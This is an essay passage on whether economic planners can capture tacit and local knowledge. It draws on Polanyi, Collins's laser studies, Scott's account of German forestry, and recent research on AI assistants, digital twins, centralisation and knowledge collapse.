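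In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary market. But the planner had a rule to meet at least 94 per cent of essential demand wherever capacity allowed, and the market had no rationing or emergency purchases. The difference shows the value of such a rule, which a government could also impose on a market economy.

Running more simulated economies could not correct these faults, because they all had the same design. Fernández Salguero concludes that the results do not show that planning is better in practice, and proposes a new version in which planners and firms face the same technology and have to gather their own information. The existing version also does not test consumer feedback, because the planner never had to learn what people wanted from what they bought. The program gave it an estimate of demand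 that was off by only about 3 per cent on average.

### Forecasting what people will take

Planners who adjust output to last month's sales assume that next month will be similar. They would order too few umbrellas just before the rainy season and too many just after it. Dapprich and Greenwood mention proposals to correct this with machine learning, which can find seasonal patterns in past purchases. Supermarkets have the same problem, and planners could presumably use their methods.

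For products that nobody has yet bought, a language model might help by acting as a "digital twin" of a particular consumer. Researchers give the model a person's answers to a long questionnaire and ask it to predict how that person would answer new questions. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared such twins across 19 studies with the people they imitated. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but models given only basic facts, such as a person's age and income, did equally well. The detailed questionnaires did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, but only to about 0.2.

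Predictions can have high accuracy and a low correlation at the same time. Suppose almost everyone rates a new juice 3 or 4 out of 5. A model that predicts 3.5 for everyone will rarely be far wrong, but its predictions don't show who likes the juice more. This may not matter to a planner who only needs to know how many bottles to order, since errors about individuals can cancel out. A bias that the twins share, such as rating new products higher than real people do, will not. The planner would discover such a bias only by putting the juice on sale.

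A forecast also cannot replace what people learn from getting what they asked for. Shalizi argues in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that even if everyone agreed on a plan and the planners carried it out perfectly, people would probably be unhappy with the result, because they can only guess what they want and what it will be like to have it. A shopper who guesses wrong about bread buys a different loaf the next day, and the planners soon see the change, but correcting a wrong guess about housing may take years. A family that asked for a bigger flat on the edge of town may find after moving that it misses its old neighbours. Consulting a perfect digital twin of the family before the move would not have prevented this, because the twin would have asked for the bigger flat too.

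## Tacit skill in forests, laboratories and call centres

Data on what shoppers buy helps planners decide what to make, but not how to make it. Much of that know-how belongs to workers who cannot fully explain what they do, and for most of the twentieth century no planner could have turned it into data. Machine learning has reopened the question of whether planners can, because computers can now learn to imitate some skills from examples without anyone stating the rules.

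### Knowing how to ride a bicycle

Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He had already given his reasons in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he argued that we can describe what we attend to, but often not what we rely on. A batsman, for example, attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat in his hands. He misses if he looks at the bat instead, because shifting attention to what we rely on spoils the performance.

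He thought recognising things worked the same way. A medical student can memorise a disease's symptoms from a textbook, but has to learn at the bedside what they look like. Witnesses who could not describe a face could build a likeness from a British police file of 550 slides of eyes, chins and other features. A good way of asking can therefore draw out some tacit knowledge, although the police treated the result as only one clue among others.

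Polanyi accepted that a film of a cyclist can show which muscles she uses, but pointed out that she could ride before anyone filmed her, and that a learner who has practised each movement still has to discover how to combine them. According to the rule for balancing he gave in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the radius of the curve at a given lean must increase with the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. But an engineer could use it to program a robot, so other people may be able to state a skill that its owner cannot.

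The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He rejected the assumption, held by many philosophers, that to act intelligently is to consult a rule and then apply it. Ryle pointed out that people can also choose and apply rules intelligently or stupidly. If doing this well required consulting a second rule, applying the second would require a third, and nobody would ever act. People must therefore be able to do some things intelligently without first consulting a rule. Knowing the rules does not guarantee skill either, since a chess pupil may know every maxim by heart and still play badly.

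In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle that a cyclist does know a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride, but grasps it in a practical form. Even if they are right, this helps a planner little, because the cyclist still cannot put the fact into words that would enable someone else to ride. Ryle's regress shows that a manual always needs a competent reader, but not how competent that reader must be. A manual that any trained mechanic can follow may be good enough.

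### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi also had an argument against central direction that does not depend on tacit knowledge. The page *Michael Polanyi* (2006) describes his example of several people assembling a jigsaw puzzle. All the pieces are on the table, and nobody has knowledge that is hard to state. Each person watches what the others have done and looks for the next piece that fits. If they had to wait for a supervisor to order every move, the group would work little faster than the supervisor could alone.

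*Michael Polanyi's Critique of Economic Planning* (Bíró, 2021) describes how Polanyi moved from criticising the public emotions behind planning to arguing that planning was administratively unmanageable. According to the P2P Foundation's *Michael Polanyi on Self-Organization and Polycentricity*, he argued in 1948 that a chain of command can adjust far fewer relations than people can by adjusting to each other directly.

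Suppose 1,000 producers each depend on 20 others, which makes 10,000 links. If they deal with each other directly, each has 20 links to manage. A director could appoint ten deputies with 100 producers each, but if the links are random, only about 1,000 fall within one deputy's group, leaving the director to handle the other 9,000. In practice, producers who depend on each other are often in the same industry or town, so sensible grouping would leave the director fewer links. Polanyi himself thought that command suited tasks that divide neatly into stages, such as moving an army.

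Polanyi called a task with many interdependent centres polycentric. In a passage from *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), quoted in *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), he wrote that many such problems, once in mathematical form, can be solved approximately by solving for one centre at a time while holding the others fixed. He regarded this as a perfect model of people adjusting to one another. The MIT team's computer improved Boston's school timetable in the same way, a few schools at a time. A computer can therefore do much of the adjusting that would overwhelm a human director, provided that someone can write the problem down, which Polanyi's claim about tacit knowledge gives reason to doubt.

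### Lasers that would not work

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how the technique for building TEA lasers spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, early in 1970. A physicist who had built one of the simpler models could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers. He interviewed their scientists and those at five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

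None of the scientists Harry Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* quotes him recalling that they ended up with something that only looked like a laser. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from one. A web page titled *Collins* quotes his book *Changing Order* (1985) as finding that nobody succeeded with the help of a go-between who had not built a laser, and that even long contact with a successful builder was sometimes not enough.

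Besides the need for tacit skill, secrecy made the laser hard to copy. One scientist said that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Another said that published articles contained enough to prove that the authors had built the laser but never enough for a reader to copy it. The builders also did not know some important facts. One had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer. Everyone had thought this property insignificant.

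Sometimes the written instructions were too strict. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used pieces of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The missing knowledge, that the shape need not be exact, could have been stated in one sentence. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved about six months and £2,000.

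Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge in science as knowledge or abilities that can be passed on by personal contact but "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words or diagrams. The difference between "cannot" and "have not" matters a great deal to a planner. Collins has since named three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational knowledge, which people could state but keep back or overlook; somatic knowledge, which consists of bodily skills; and collective knowledge, which comes from living in a society. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge of what drivers will tolerate, which differs between Amsterdam and Delhi.

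On this account, much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational. One later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt had worked. His study is strong evidence that early written instructions were inadequate, but weaker evidence that adequate ones were impossible. He made a similar concession, that a laboratory could always have reinvented the laser.

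### The calculated forest

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott uses German forestry to illustrate what states lose when they simplify. By his account, officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady revenue from their woods and needed to know how much timber they had. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They hammered a nail of the matching colour into every tree, and the number of nails used gave the number of trees of each size. Officials could then estimate the timber in the whole forest using a standard volume for each size.

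They could then calculate how much to cut. An Austrian rule of 1788 set the yearly cut at

growth + (actual stock − normal stock) ÷ rotation

where the rotation is the number of years from planting to felling, and the normal stock is half of one year's growth times the rotation. Suppose a forest grows by 5,000 cubic metres a year, the rotation is 100 years and the stock is 200,000 cubic metres. The normal stock is 250,000, so foresters should cut 5,000 − 500 = 4,500 cubic metres a year and let the stock build up.

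A forest of one fast-growing species, in rows of the same age, makes the calculation easier and the revenue higher. German foresters planted large areas with Norway spruce and pine, and cleared away undergrowth and dead wood. The first crop did very well. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that the trouble took about a century to become clear, and that two or three generations of pure spruce had reduced production by 20 to 30 per cent. Scott's explanation is that the first spruces lived off soil the old mixed forest had built up. Uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and insects, and foresters later put up nest boxes to bring back the birds.

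If growth in the example fell by a quarter, to 3,750 cubic metres, foresters who kept cutting 4,500 would reduce the stock by 750 a year. They could correct this by measuring again, so the rule would still protect them from running out of timber, but it would not restore the lost growth.

Villagers lost out much sooner. They had used the woods for grazing, fodder, medicines, resin and animal bedding, none of which appeared in the timber accounts. The accounts were a proxy objective that left out most of what people wanted from a forest. Villagers could have told officials about these uses, and often complained loudly when they lost them. The accounts omitted them because the revenue belonged to the state, not because nobody could describe them.

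### Practical knowledge and its limits

Scott called practical local knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word for cunning. One of his best examples comes from the Malaysian village where he lived, where red ants were ruining the fruit of a mango tree. An old man named Mat Isa knew that small black ants would fight the red ants, and that they laid their eggs in dried palm fronds. He set out fronds until the black ants had colonised them, then leaned the fronds against the tree. No general book on mangoes would have told him what to do in that garden. Scott could describe the method in a paragraph, but it is hard to write down the years of watching ants that had enabled Mat Isa to think of it.

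Forest historians and foresters have questioned several parts of Scott's story about Germany. Joachim Radkau has argued that rulers and industries often exaggerated the wood shortages that justified state control, which supports Scott's suspicion of officials. The condition of the old woods fits his account less well, because many were already in poor shape by 1800 after long overcutting and grazing. Villagers also removed nutrients from the soil by raking up fallen leaves for bedding in their cattle sheds. They knew how useful the leaves were there but understood much less about how removing them affected the trees. Foresters often planted spruce or pine on this land because little else would grow.

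The later losses are also in dispute. In his review *Sustainability of Forest Plantations* (1999), the British forester Julian Evans concluded that the poor second and third crops of spruce reported from Saxony in the 1920s came mainly from planting on unsuitable sites, and that young spruce there now grows faster than similar stands did 50 or 100 years ago. In *Growth Trends in European Forests* (1996), Heinrich Spiecker and colleagues found faster growth in many parts of the continent. Likely causes include nitrogen pollution and better management. These findings are evidence against a general rule that the second crop must fail, but not against the claim that uniform stands are risky. After the droughts that began in 2018, bark beetles killed spruce across hundreds of thousands of hectares in Germany.

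Not all scientific foresters trusted the tables either. Wilhelm Pfeil, who directed the Prussian forestry academy, told his students to ask the trees how they wanted to grow, because they would teach them better than books. Karl Gayer, a professor in Munich, argued for mixed forests in the 1880s. The divide between formula and practical judgement therefore existed within the profession as well as between foresters and villagers.

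Better knowledge of the soil probably would not have saved the mixed forest. In 1849 the German forester Martin Faustmann showed how to value land by discounting all its future harvests. At 3 per cent interest, a harvest worth 1,000 thalers in 100 years is worth 52 thalers today, and one in 200 years is worth 2.7. Losing a quarter of the second harvest therefore costs only 0.7 thalers today. A forester who foresaw this loss perfectly and maximised the land's value by Faustmann's method would still have planted spruce if its first harvest were worth even slightly more than the mixed forest's. The fault would have been in his objective, which local knowledge could not have corrected.

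### The call centre's best agents

Machine learning tests more directly whether a skill can be separated from the person who has it. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, point out that such systems use examples to find patterns that nobody can reduce to explicit rules. They call the resulting knowledge "codifiable to machines but not humans". A firm can copy this knowledge at almost no cost, which it could never do with an experienced employee's knowledge.

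Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond measured the effect of one such system in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about a large company's software by text chat. The company introduced an assistant based on a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its developers trained it on past chats labelled with how long each took, whether it solved the problem, and whether the agent was one of the company's best. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore.

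The company gave agents the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had just received it with others who had not, allowing for existing differences between them. Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30 per cent. The best and most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

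The novices seem to have learned some of the skill themselves. Their writing came to resemble that of the best agents. When technical faults cut off the assistant's suggestions, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before receiving it. If they had only been copying its replies, they would have slowed down again.

It is unclear whether this skill was tacit in Polanyi's sense. The assistant's suggestions were explicit sentences, but it had learned which sentence to use with which customer. The best agents probably could not have written a full set of rules for that, though nobody had tried very hard to get them to. A good handbook and a few weeks beside an experienced colleague might have achieved part of the same gain. The study shows that a computer can pass on skill that a firm had failed to write down, which is useful to a manager whether or not anyone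 could have written it down.

The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to handle common ones, and the assistant had too few examples of very rare ones. It also dealt only with text, and someone who repairs machines by hand leaves a much poorer record of what they do.

### Who decides once knowledge can move?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use a model to work out who should control a business, depending on whether its local knowledge can be transferred from the people who hold it. In the model, two managers run cafés for a headquarters. Each can put effort into learning her neighbourhood's tastes, but no contract can specify that effort. Whoever owns a café can bargain for more when the managers and headquarters divide the gains, and so has more reason to invest in it.

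In the model, each of the three parties is paid the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over every possible order of joining. A manager joins before headquarters in half of the orders, and is then paid what her effort would be worth without headquarters. In a sixth of the orders she joins when only headquarters is there, and in a third she joins last. When she joins last, her reward is the same whoever owns the cafés, so we can leave that case out.

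Suppose that some extra effort is worth €60 when one café works with headquarters, and €30 if its manager runs it alone. If she owns the café, her reward for the effort includes €60 ÷ 6 + €30 ÷ 2 = €25. If headquarters owns both cafés, she earns nothing on her own, so she gets only €60 ÷ 6 = €10. The second café adds nothing to this, because its ovens are useless to headquarters without its own manager's knowledge of its customers. So it is better for the managers to own the cafés. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the man on the spot.

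Now suppose that AI makes both managers' knowledge transferable. Headquarters can combine the two cafés and their information, which multiplies the value of the effort by *λ*. The manager's €10 becomes *λ* × €10, and exceeds €25 if *λ* is above 2.5. In general, central ownership is better if

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

where *α* is the share of the value that a manager could realise alone, here one half. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership also gives headquarters more reason to invest.

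Headquarters must also be able to process the information. With *N* cafés, of which it can handle *K*, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

If there are 100 cafés and headquarters can handle only 50, *λ* must be above about 3.0 to favour central control. If headquarters can handle all 100, about 1.5 is enough. Better AI therefore favours central control in two ways, by making knowledge transferable and by raising *K*, the number of cafés headquarters can handle.

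The model assumes that the three parties agree on what counts as a gain. This is reasonable for a café chain seeking profit, but Boston could not have used the model to decide how to weigh teenagers' sleep against parents' jobs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect exceptions where messages travel too slowly, cases are too rare to learn from, or people want a human to decide.

As early evidence, they point to Mrs. Fields Cookies, a chain that used a computer system in the 1980s to decide when its shops should mix dough, what they should bake and when they should give away samples. The founder, Debbi Fields, said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". They also cite Walmart's central control of its stock, and the share of American retail sales that goes to the four largest firms in a sector, which rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. These trends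 fit the model, but they began long before machines could learn tacit skills, and cheap imports or bulk buying could explain much of the concentration.

### The reply that knowledge can move outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that the same technology could spread control more widely. He writes that in a franchise such as a café chain, the tacit knowledge is often at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains, while much of what the local cafés do is already written in a manual. If AI made that knowledge transferable, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain. He also expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, and cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well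 as teams without it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the logic can run in this direction, though they still expect central control to prevail where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other. The disagreement is therefore mostly about two factual questions, whose knowledge becomes transferable and how much a business gains from joint direction. The Mrs. Fields system may support Goldfarb's argument, if the rules it sent to the shops came from the founder's own experience of selling biscuits, although it also centralised decisions.

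In the call centre, skill passed from the best agents to the weakest through a central system. Agents still decided what to send, but the company chose the system and the examples it learned from. The company could instead have let the software answer customers directly. The choice between these two uses partly determines who gains. Ide and Talamàs find in their model that AI which only advises tends to help the least knowledgeable workers most, while AI that works on its own raises total output more but mainly benefits the most knowledgeable.

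### Records of sales and knowledge of customers

Hayek's shopkeeper might have known that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's sales data now give its head office the advantage. Kiesling and others reply that such data are not yet knowledge. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint on AI and socialist planning, similarly argues that AI models compress regularities from economies coordinated by markets, but cannot supply the knowledge that entrepreneurs create when they try something new. In particular, data from a non-market economy would not reveal what people would have bid to put resources to other uses.

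Sales records can miss demand that a shopkeeper notices. Suppose a shop sells all ten of its tubs of peppermint ice cream, then three more customers ask for it, and one of them says she will go elsewhere in future. The sales data show ten tubs sold, but the shopkeeper knows that she could have sold thirteen and has lost a regular. Head office could reduce this gap by recording when each flavour runs out or by asking shopkeepers what customers request. The gap is therefore a reason to collect better data and does not prove that data can never be enough.

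The argument about new products is stronger, but it applies to a chain of shops as much as to Dapprich's planners, and a chain can try a new flavour in five of its shops. Rival owners may well run better experiments than one organisation, but that would be because of their incentives and variety rather than the nature of data.

### When people stop learning

Workers who rely on a system that learned from their predecessors may stop producing the knowledge that the next version needs. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this problem. In the model, a good decision combines general knowledge, which a community shares, with knowledge of one's own situation. People who make the effort to learn gain both, and add a little to the shared knowledge. AI advice about their own situation gives them less reason to make that effort.

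A much simpler invented example shows how this can go wrong. The value of a person's decision is the stock of general knowledge multiplied by how well she understands her own situation. The stock is 60. Studying costs 10 and gives her an understanding of 0.8, so she gains 48 − 10 = 38. AI then gives her an understanding of 0.7 for free, which is worth 42. Studying would now add only 6, less than it costs, so everyone stops studying. Nobody is then adding to the stock, and it shrinks by a tenth each year.

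| Years since people stopped studying | General knowledge | Value of a decision with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 42 |
| 1 | 54 | 38 |
| 10 | 21 | 15 |
| 15 | 12.4 | 9 |

Everyone gains at first, but by the second year they are slightly worse off than before AI arrived. No individual has a reason to resume studying, because one person's effort hardly changes the stock. If the AI disappeared after ten years, studying would be worth 0.8 × 21, or about 17, and people would start again. After fifteen years it would be worth just under 10, too little to justify the effort, so people would not resume.

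In the full model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, but very accurate AI can cause collective knowledge to collapse if people cut back sharply on learning. MIT's summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), suggests temporarily banning such AI to rebuild the stock of knowledge, then permanently capping its accuracy. To do this, a regulator would need to know how people's effort responds to each level of accuracy, which would be very hard to measure. Better ways to pool what people learn, such as public forums, look like a safer remedy because they always help in the model.

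The evidence so far is only suggestive. MIT cites falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) mentions two studies of individual skill. In one, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), experienced Polish doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before AI became routine and in 22 per cent a few months afterwards. The doctors were not assigned at random, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed. In the other study, software developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned without AI. The call-centre agents, by contrast, kept some of what the assistant had taught them. The difference may depend on whether people practise the skill while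 using the system or leave the work to it.

### Old skill in new circumstances

Imitating last year's best agents is valuable as long as this year's problems are similar. Suppose the software company releases a new version in which the usual fix for an error message deletes the customer's files. The old chats all recommend that fix. The first agents to see the damage have to work out what has changed, and the assistant can learn the right answer only after someone has found it and the company has added it to the examples. That may take a long time if every agent sends the suggested reply without thinking. The company could also give the assistant the technical notes for the new version, but they may not mention a fault that nobody expected.

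Machine learning can also go beyond past skill when there is a quick and reliable test of success. When a computer plays Go against itself, the result of each game shows whether its moves were good enough, so it can discover moves that no person has shown it. Mathematical proofs offer a similar test. Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 someone announced that they had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to a well-known conjecture, and that a brief calculation can verify the counterexample. They also report the mathematician Terence Tao's worry that people who obtain such results from a computer often cannot answer questions about them, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. The result is new and correct, but for a time nobody may understand it well enough to teach it or build on it.

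A laser either works or does not, though a laboratory may need weeks to build each one. Few planning problems have such a good test. A call centre can tell within minutes whether a customer is satisfied, but not whether she will still be using the software next year. When a forester plants a new mixture of trees for a climate that none of his predecessors worked in, the result may not be known for a hundred years. He can look at how seedlings cope with drought, compare warmer regions and run simulations. An AI system could help him with all of these, but neither he nor the system has any examples of what such a forest is like when it is old.
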